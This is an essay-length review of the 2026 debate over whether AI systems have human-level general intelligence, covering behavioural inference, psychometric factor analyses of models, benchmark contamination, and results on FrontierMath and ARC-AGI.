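*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), makes the fullest recent case for treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than its definition. They point out that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from how people talk, act and solve problems, and Daily Nous quotes their comment that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They think we should judge machines the same way.

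They start from clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. For anything in between, they look for breadth (ability in several fields) and depth (strong performance within each). They propose no exact threshold, since any would be arbitrary. Erika Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence in a summary for the University of California.

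| Tier | What a system has to show |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models already met the first two tiers. Other researchers at their university had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual human. Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman tier, because hardly any people would meet it either. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that bear on that tier.

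Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. You list the possible explanations for what you have observed and believe the one that accounts for it best. If a system solves problems in a dozen fields, it may have general competence, or it may be a "stochastic parrot" that only recombines patterns from its training data. As Johnson describes the parrot hypothesis, it implies that the system must fail on truly new problems, so each success on one is evidence against it. A store of answers small enough to exist also becomes a less credible explanation with every new kind of question the system handles. Only its size rules out Block's full table, because the table would give every good answer that a thinking system would give, and so no answer could count against it.

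Jochen Szangolies objects that the commentary moves between defining intelligence by behaviour and inferring it from behaviour. It does start from a common definition of general intelligence, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. The difference matters for one of its replies to critics, who say that language models have no internal model of the world. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model as long as it can work out how things would go in other circumstances. Block's table could answer any such question, so by this definition it has a world model too. Their reply would be stronger if it claimed only that such answers are evidence of a world model. They could then accept that the evidence misleads in the case of the table and still argue that it doesn't for language models.

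### Does it matter who made the machine?

Tim Maudlin thinks the commentary's definition fails because a large enough lookup table would satisfy it. He also argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone, and this argument doesn't depend on the table. In his comment on Daily Nous, he says that we learn what intelligence is from our own case and attribute it to others when we have good reason to believe they are doing something similar. If a person gives good answers without a phone to cheat with, we know that a human brain produced them. That is important information, and an inference to the best explanation should use all the information available.

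Maudlin compares judging intelligence from behaviour to judging whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant. Usually a quick look is enough. But if you knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, and that you might be holding one, it would be rational to stop trusting a quick look. Chen and colleagues say that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio. Maudlin can agree, since he would trust the inference more for an alien that had presumably evolved, even one made of silicon, than for a computer that a large team of engineers had built.

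In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) says that engineers design language models to produce the outward signs of thought, and that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This circularity is a serious problem if developers train a model on the test itself. But not every test of a trained ability is circular, since schools can legitimately examine pupils on what they have taught them.

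Some signs of intelligence are also much easier to fake than others. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. A wax apple may look real, but it can't be eaten. Maudlin's comparison therefore casts more doubt on evidence such as a thoughtful tone or a convincing personality than on a working program or a correct proof.

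Maudlin is right that treating people and machines fairly doesn't mean demanding the same amount of evidence from both, because we start out knowing different things about them. But when another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him that a very unhuman system was intelligent, he replied, "of course not". His point about background information can't support that answer. Knowing who made a machine may lower the starting probability that it is intelligent, but enough evidence can overcome any starting probability above zero. He relies instead on the lookup table, which shows only that no behaviour makes intelligence logically certain. Inferring intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour doesn't require certainty. He also offers language models as a smaller example than the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

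### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons went on to sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained task.

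Their main example compares people with language models as judges of how reliable news sources are. The two groups often reached the same final classification. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to classify the source confidently, even when the material they were given flagged the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that behavioural similarity alone provides "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation.

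The example does not support so strong a conclusion. The researchers found the difference in what the judges said and how confidently they said it, which is also behaviour, although it did not show in the final classifications. The same is true of a medical study they cite, in which models remained accurate even when key inputs were missing. A model that still gets the answer without the information it should need is probably using some shortcut, and a tester can discover that without looking inside the model. These examples are better evidence for making tests more thorough than for abandoning them.

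Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they say required flexible competence in new situations. But Legg and Hutter's definition, one of those they cite as setting the original standard, depends only on what an agent achieves, so a suitable lookup table could meet it. Their appeal to history therefore supports using a wider range of tests, but not their claim that mechanisms matter.

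Behaviour can also provide some evidence about the processes behind it if a tester compares answers across settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief from some of a model's actions, then used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate when the question's framing, subject or both changed, and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in what the models did. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. If a model answered each kind of prompt from a separate stored habit, a belief inferred in one setting should be of little use for predicting its actions in another. The result therefore counts against that explanation for the strongest models, though it doesn't show that they hold beliefs in the way people do.

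### What fifty fresh questions can show

Suppose a tester is considering two hypotheses about a model: it has a general method that solves 80% of a certain kind of question, or it has memorised examples, which would get it only 30% of new questions right. To update the odds with Bayes' rule, the tester divides the probability of the test result under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, then multiplies the prior odds in favour of the first by that ratio.

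If the questions were in the training data, both hypotheses predict success. If both predict 95%, for example, any score is equally probable under either, so the score doesn't change the odds between them.

Now suppose that the tester writes 50 new, independent questions, and the model gets 40 right.

1. Each right answer is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, times as probable if the model has a general method. Forty of them multiply the odds in favour of the method by about 1.1 × 10¹⁷.
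2. Each wrong answer is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, times as probable if the model has only memorised examples. Ten of them divide the odds by about 276,000.
3. Overall, the result favours the general method by about 4 × 10¹¹ to 1.

A tester who initially thought memorisation a million times likelier than the general method would end up favouring the general method by about 400,000 to 1. Low expectations of machines are therefore not enough to make memorisation the likelier explanation.

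The huge ratio depends on the questions being independent and new. If there were really only five questions, each asked in ten slightly different wordings, getting four of the five right would favour the general method by only about 14 to 1. Or suppose there is a 1% chance that the questions leaked into the training data, and that a model that memorised them would also score about 80%. Then the ratio can't exceed about 100 to 1, however many questions the tester adds.

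Even with perfect questions, the result counts only against rivals that predicted failure. Suppose the model may instead have picked up shortcuts that work on 80% of questions in this style but break down elsewhere. That hypothesis predicts the same score as the general method, so the test can't change the odds between them. Here is how the result would affect two people who start with different opinions:

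| | General method | Shortcuts | Memorised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, before the test | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Optimist, after | 50% | 50% | About 0% |
| Sceptic, before the test | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| Sceptic, after | 1% | 99% | About 0% |

Both people have updated correctly on the same score, and both have rejected memorisation as an explanation. They still disagree because the sceptic started out thinking shortcuts were much more likely than a general method. Maudlin's information about engineers would be a reason to share that starting point.

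They could settle the matter with a test for which the remaining hypotheses predict different scores. Suppose the tester changes the rules of the problems so that a general method would still solve 70% of them, but shortcuts would solve only 20%. If the model solves 14 out of 20, that score is about 115,000 times more likely if it uses a general method than if it uses shortcuts, and even the sceptic should now be more than 99.9% sure that it uses a general method.

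This works only if supporters of a rival hypothesis say where the model would fail. In a discussion among philosophers, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), two commenters argued that language models only interpolate, meaning that they handle cases between examples they have seen. One of them thought that most of what people do is interpolation too, in which case the hypothesis predicts most of the same successes as general intelligence. The other said that models could not be expected to produce original proofs, and the mathematical results of later 2026 count heavily against that version of the hypothesis. A third commenter pointed out that almost any new input to a neural network counts as extrapolation, because it can differ from earlier inputs in so many ways.

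In October 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a rival explanation that is easier to test. Independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that GPT-6 Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation rather than true general intelligence. If they are right, the scores should fall sharply when outsiders write their own plain prompts.

### Mistakes no person would make

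One commenter on Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. The models drew the possum well, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter blamed the way developers attach image systems to language models, and expected developers to fix the problem within a few years. Many people think such mistakes show that there was never any understanding behind the models' good answers.

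In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. They argue that we should expect a system built very differently from us to fail in different places, so a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't, but we don't conclude that people are unintelligent.

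Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. In a 2019 study, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers had learned nothing real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about drawing conclusions from a machine's successes. A high score on an IQ test may go with wider abilities in people, but that doesn't justify assuming the same of a machine.

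People who mean different things by "intelligence" can disagree about whether a strange mistake counts against it, and more test results won't settle that disagreement. Maudlin attributes intelligence to things that do something appropriately similar to what we do, so for him an unhumanlike mistake is direct evidence against it. Chen and colleagues don't require a humanlike design, so they can treat the same mistake as a sign that the system is unlike us.

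Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, a mistake matters more the more goals it interferes with. Misplacing labels on a possum spoils few tasks, but sounding equally confident whether right or wrong can spoil almost any. When critics complain that models make false statements, Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that philosophy professors can usually say roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. If that is right, the difference affects how far anyone can rely on the model, whether or not its errors resemble human ones.

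Strange mistakes also make a system's test answers weaker evidence of how it would answer other questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as "analogy" and "sunk cost fallacy", and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. But even for concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example or edit one.

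Those models, which included GPT-4o, are long out of date, and newer ones may do much better. But the reasoning still holds for any system whose misunderstandings could differ from ours. A tester can agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that such a system may be highly intelligent and still need to ask it many more questions than they would ask a person.

There may also be no single property that all this evidence supports. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature commentary, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. Testers can still apply Bayes' rule to one ability at a time, but they would have to consider the rival explanations again for each one, since the same model could have a general method for algebra and little more than stock phrases for giving legal advice.

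## Whether tests built for people measure the same thing in machines

A clinical intelligence test takes an hour or two and covers a tiny part of what a person can do, but psychologists use it to draw conclusions about much of the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the structure of such tests to machines. Anyone who reads a high score on their battery as a sign of one general ability assumes that this structure works for machines as it does for people.

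### Why a short test can stand for a broad ability

A few questions can represent many if a tester draws them at random from a known range, as in Shieber's dartboard. But nobody can list all cognitive tasks, so a test of general intelligence can't rely on random draws alone. Tests for people also rely on the fact that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a common factor, *g*, explained it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises what psychologists have found since. The pattern holds across many test batteries and cultures. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and it helps predict job performance and educational attainment. *g* scores from independently constructed batteries correlate at more than 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

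To see where such percentages come from, suppose a battery has *K* tests and every pair of them correlates at *r*. The best single summary of the scores then captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If every pair of ten tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance in people's standardised scores. That share would be only 10% if the tests were uncorrelated, and a person's result on one would not help predict their results on the other nine.

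A common factor need not reflect a single underlying ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that *g* could arise if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Predicting people's performance doesn't require settling this dispute, because the short test works either way. But the dispute matters to anyone who agrees with Block, because two populations could show the same correlations for different reasons.

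### When the same score means something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to. Suppose an examiner estimates people's vocabulary by asking them to define 40 words chosen at random from a dictionary of 20,000. Someone who defines 30 of them probably knows about 15,000 words. But a candidate who has memorised the examiner's manual will define all 40 and may know hardly any others, so that candidate's score is not a valid estimate of vocabulary.

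Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the condition that the manual breaks. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) states it as

*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*).

Here *x* is the score, *w* is the property of interest, *v* is the test-taker's group, and *F* gives the probabilities of the possible scores. The equation means that once we know someone's vocabulary, learning their group shouldn't change the score we expect. It fails in the example because a reader who knows 15,000 words averages 30 without the manual and gets 40 with it. The paper found a similar failure in personality questionnaires, whose items related to the underlying traits quite differently in models' answers than in people's. Either those early models had no human-like personality or the questionnaires measured something else in them.

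A test can measure different things in people and models even when the models have not memorised the answers. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models whose parameters anyone can download. In one task, digit span, people hear a string of digits and repeat it forwards or backwards from memory. The models were much more accurate than people at repeating nine digits forwards (75% against 33%) but much less accurate at repeating three digits backwards (61% against 96%). The digits stayed in the models' input throughout, so the forward task required only copying. Hou and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as estimates of memory capacity.

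The order of difficulty can also differ between people and machines. An examiner who sees a pupil solve a hard equation can usually skip the easy ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, for most datasets, the correlation between what models found hard and human measures of difficulty was close to zero or negative. Other studies have found closer agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. An examiner testing a machine would therefore be unwise to skip the easy questions.

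### Is there a common factor among models?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a common factor that, according to Krakauer, explained about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both figures are higher than usual for *g* in people.

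But models' scores on different tests may correlate because the models differ in size. Similarly, if you tested children aged from 5 to 18, spelling would correlate with long jump because the older children would be better at both. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined models' scores on 19 varied language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for the number of parameters. He concludes that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a stand-in for size. Size doesn't seem to be a complete explanation, though, since a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial.

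Krakauer asked whether the common factor has changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible model-benchmark scores were missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

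| Models compared | Number | Share explained by the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The drop from 90% to 77% in the first two rows shows how much of the apparent generality came from later models being better at everything. Even without that trend, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Krakauer attributes the drop in the last two rows to developers beginning to specialise, after a period when they all built larger models by much the same recipe. On four of the benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, among models released after September 2024 that reason at length before answering.

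That last figure rests on only four models, and seven is also a small sample. Krakauer says the results are provisional. His statistical tests confirm a common factor in every group large enough to test, but never a second one. The fall may also have happened without any models specialising. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to chance, so correlations weaken.

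Krakauer also reports that after he removes the common factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees an average close to this. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is removed, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern among the pairs may still be informative, since competition mathematics correlates positively with science and school arithmetic with coding.

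Even if models have a common factor, the more specific abilities beneath it may not match ours. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups by the human ability each was designed to study, such as working memory. They then predicted models' scores on each task from their scores on the rest. Giving extra weight to tasks in the same group reduced the error by only 3%, which was not clearly different from zero, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Hendrycks and colleagues base their ten abilities on correlations among people's test scores. If models' scores on the "working memory" tasks don't correlate in the same way, a score of 4% for working memory is only a total for those tasks.

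The result is suggestive but not decisive. The groups were not the ten used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a direct comparison with human groupings was inconclusive, and all but three of the models answered without reasoning first. Some differences from people also shrank in larger models. In the Stroop task, test-takers must name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The conflict raised the average model's error rate by 37 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, the increase was about 9 points.

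A common factor describes a population of models. It shows that a model with a higher score on one benchmark will probably score higher on similar ones, but not that any single model has a single property that produces all its scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that testers don't need to assume such a property. In their example, an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it has "athletic intelligence". They propose measuring a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks.

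Under a performance-based definition of intelligence, somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks. Giving up the idea of an underlying intelligence makes that choice more important, because without a common factor to connect tested tasks with untested ones, the sample has to represent the whole range fairly.

### One score for an uneven profile

People's abilities tend to go together, so a person's average score seldom hides a complete inability. GPT-5's scores on the Hendrycks battery ranged from 0 to 100%, so for a machine the method of averaging matters a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, but they simply add the ten scores, which lets high scores make up for very low ones.

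Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The *s* values are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Take a system with scores of 90 and 10. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, 30, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 18. A system with two scores of 50 gets 50 every time. Fourati doesn't choose one value of *p*, but takes the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

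AGI score = ½ ∫ AGI*ₚ* d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (The published total for GPT-5 is 57%, but Fourati uses 58%.) GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage causes most of its drop. Any zero makes the average zero when *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number to avoid this.

The coherence score is therefore very sensitive when one ability scores near zero. Suppose GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1%. The ordinary average would rise by 0.1 percentage points, while the coherence score, calculated from the published profile, would rise from about 23% to about 36%. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement in memory would make a system about 50% more general.

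Fourati argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%, but these are percentages of different things, so their closeness means little. The case for a stricter average is stronger when a task needs every ability at once. A system that must learn a job over several months can't make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics, whereas a translation service may never need to recognise a melody. Both methods give 100% only to a system with full marks in everything, so the choice between them affects how far a system appears to be from AGI, but not what counts as AGI.

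### From the tested tasks to the rest

Even a valid score is not enough on its own to support most of the claims people make with it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that adding further studies may not be enough either, because two inferences can each be well supported without supporting the conclusion someone draws by combining them.

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant documents, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. The reviewed memos could still be unreliable. If the tool's search misses a decisive case for one request in five, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both studies are correct, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in front of them. In a similar real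 case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools searched trusted databases, but a later study found such content in more than 17% of answers from two leading products.

Joining studies can fail even when they examine the same systems doing the same work. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects overall:

| | Defective drafts | Caught by reviewers | Defects left | Defects expected from the 90% rate |
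|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring system | 40 | 39 | 1 | 4 |
| High-scoring system | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts, and the 90% catch rate is accurate. But the stronger system's final memos are worse because its mistakes are subtle, while the weaker system's are obvious and easier for reviewers to catch. To predict the quality of the final memos, an evaluator needs to know how well review works on each system's drafts, which neither a benchmark score nor an overall catch rate measures.

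Reynolds applies the same reasoning to AGI test batteries. Success at law, mathematics and coding could come from general capability or from skill at short, self-contained written problems. Adding ten more subjects in the same format would make the battery look broader but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations. Testers have to vary what the questions have in common, for instance by setting tasks that last for days, leave out necessary information or involve other people.

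Correlations between tests can't replace this work, because scores can correlate as expected and still fail to predict behaviour. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave models questionnaires about prejudice written for people. The scores correlated much as psychological theory predicts, so models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behaviour in matching practical tasks, the rankings for both sexism and racism were roughly the reverse of those from the questionnaires.

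Evaluators can sometimes avoid a long inference from test scores by testing a system directly on the work it will do. A law firm, for example, can test the complete system on a sample of its own requests and measure the defects left after review. Good results would justify using the system for such requests, whether or not it is generally intelligent. They wouldn't show what the system could do in a setting nobody has sampled, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a system is an AGI.

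### A ban on tools is a condition on process

Hendrycks and colleagues bar external tools from some of their tests, including those of long-term memory, so that a strength can't hide a weakness. In their view, a search tool can hide that a model doesn't reliably recall what it learned in training, or that it has no lasting store of its own experiences. They would accept other remedies, such as a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

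Suppose two assistants meet a user called Anna on Monday and greet her by name on Tuesday. One searched a file of notes, while the other's parameters had changed. Their behaviour is identical, but under the ban only the second gets credit for remembering. The ban therefore adds a condition on how the system reaches its answers to a battery that grades the answers themselves. Block said a definition of intelligence must include a condition of this kind, but his is different, because the ban would not rule out his table, which consults nothing outside itself.

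Krakauer objects to testing models without the tools they normally use. He compares it to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He argues that much of what distinguishes human thought came from accumulated tools, such as writing and mathematical notation, rather than from improvements to the brain. On this view, intelligence belongs to the person and their tools together, so a system that keeps good notes has a good memory.

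The ban is also hard to apply consistently. When GPT-5 took the tests, it could write out its reasoning before answering some questions. If a notes file counts as a workaround for poor memory, it's unclear why written reasoning doesn't count as a workaround for poor reasoning. A rule based on whether an aid is inside or outside the system depends on where someone draws the boundary, and developers can move that boundary by building the notes file into the product.

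The best defence of the ban is a comparison with schools. Schools forbid calculators in some arithmetic tests, although adults carry one everywhere, partly because they want the score to predict how well a pupil will cope with later mathematics. A pupil with a calculator can get the right product without knowing when to multiply. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues think that retrieving documents can't replace the integrated memory needed to learn from long experience. If they are right, the ban makes a short test a better predictor of performance on untested tasks.

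Testers can check whether a notes file can stand in for memory by giving a system with such a file a job that takes several weeks and depends on what it learns along the way. If the system failed, the ban on tools would have been a useful warning. If it did as well as a person, the performance-based definition would give no reason to withhold credit, and only someone who cared how the system remembered could still object. Running each test with and without tools would show how much an ability depends on them. The version with tools matters more to anyone deciding whether to use or restrict a product, because that is the version people will have.

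Answers alone don't show whether a model recalled a fact or a company's server searched for it, just as they don't show that Shieber's machine forwards its questions to a person. A tester who bans searching has to control the machine, see a record of its connections, or trust the developer to comply.

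## Tests whose answers cannot have been stored

A model without internet access can still recall answers it saw in training. Researchers call a test contaminated if the training data contained its questions or close variants of them. Suppose 30% of a test's questions were in the training data, and a model answers all of those from memory but can solve only 40% of the rest. It will score 58%, the same as a model that never saw the questions and can solve 58% of them.

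Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that every benchmark score mixes ability with exposure in this way, and that nobody can measure the inflation afterwards because the training data are neither public nor fixed. That is usually true of old public tests, but testers can also limit exposure beforehand. They can do this in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

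| Type of test | What it rules out | What a system could still have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Answers copied from a published test | Leaked questions, or the same questions from another source |
| Rewritten questions | Answers to the exact original wording | A recipe for that kind of question |
| Newly written questions | Answers to any earlier version | Methods that work on similar questions |
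| Interactive tasks in new settings | A prepared answer or list of moves | General strategies for such tasks |
| Unsolved problems | Any answer that people already knew | Known techniques, or a solution nobody had noticed |

### Secret questions and altered ones

Some models can recite test questions, which reveals that they have seen them before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each question in a popular public test set. It completed the question correctly more than half the time, which mathematical skill alone doesn't explain. It could not do this for questions published after its release. Coding tests have the same problem. One model, asked to fix an old bug in the software library numpy, reproduced the original fix character for character, including an idiosyncratic comment. But a model that can't recite a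 question may still have benefited from seeing it, so these checks are better at detecting contamination than ruling it out.

Keeping the questions secret helps only if the developer can't see them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take professional mathematicians hours to solve. Science News reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its data while developing the model. Even without such an arrangement, anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the questions there, which makes them a little less secret each time.

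Testers can also rewrite questions that a model may have seen. Suppose Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4 eggs, leaving 32. A model that has stored only the answer "32" will fail if the tester changes 3 boxes to 5, but one that has stored the recipe "multiply, then subtract" will correctly answer 56. The tester has to change the structure of the problem so that the recipe fails too, for example by asking how many boxes Anna must buy to have at least 50 eggs left after breaking 4.

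The best-known early studies of this kind, both from 2024, started from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the best models of the time scored nearly the same on both sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and varying the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by as much as 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a problem was smaller than average.

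Huang and colleagues went further in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) by changing 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and some models applied the old method anyway. The drop is hard to interpret because the altered problems may be harder. Giving both versions to people would show how large a drop to expect from difficulty alone. The models tested are long out of date, so these studies are now more useful for designing tests than for judging current systems.

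### New questions at the edge of mathematics

Writing new questions from scratch removes the need to disguise old ones. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch AI's scores for the revised version. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported that it also solved the last problem in the set that no model had solved before, in the same month.

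OpenAI's access to FrontierMath data is a reason for caution about Astra's score, but it can't explain how a competitor's model reached 88%. A model could still have stored the Tier 4 answers, because the problem writers know them and a leaked answer key would take up hardly any space, as with any fixed set of problems.

### Games whose rules the player must discover

The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to test whether a system can learn something unfamiliar, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured grids, as the first version did. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle with no training. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so players must work out the controls as well as the goal.

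| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Winner of a public contest | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the firm Poetiq | 54% | $30 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
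| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapter that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | – |

Subasioglu and Subasioglu cited ARC-AGI-2 as a test on which systems that had mastered its predecessor scored only a few per cent. The leading models now score much higher, but ARC Prize's *Results* show that skill at one version still may not carry over to the next. Two models from autumn 2026, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 82% and 84% respectively on ARC-AGI-2, but 3% and 72% on ARC-AGI-3. The software around a model can explain part of such a gap. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with software that kept the reasoning.

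The size argument, which rules out storing Block's conversations, does not apply to ARC-AGI-3 games. A judge can type anything, but a game always responds to the same moves in the same way, so a system that had seen it before would need to store only one winning list of moves. A hundred moves fit in a few hundred bytes. The test works because the games used for scoring are unfamiliar.

Astra's records suggest that it worked out the rules, because they show steps that a system would not need if it had memorised the moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had devised, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it write code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols,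 and checked its predictions against what happened.

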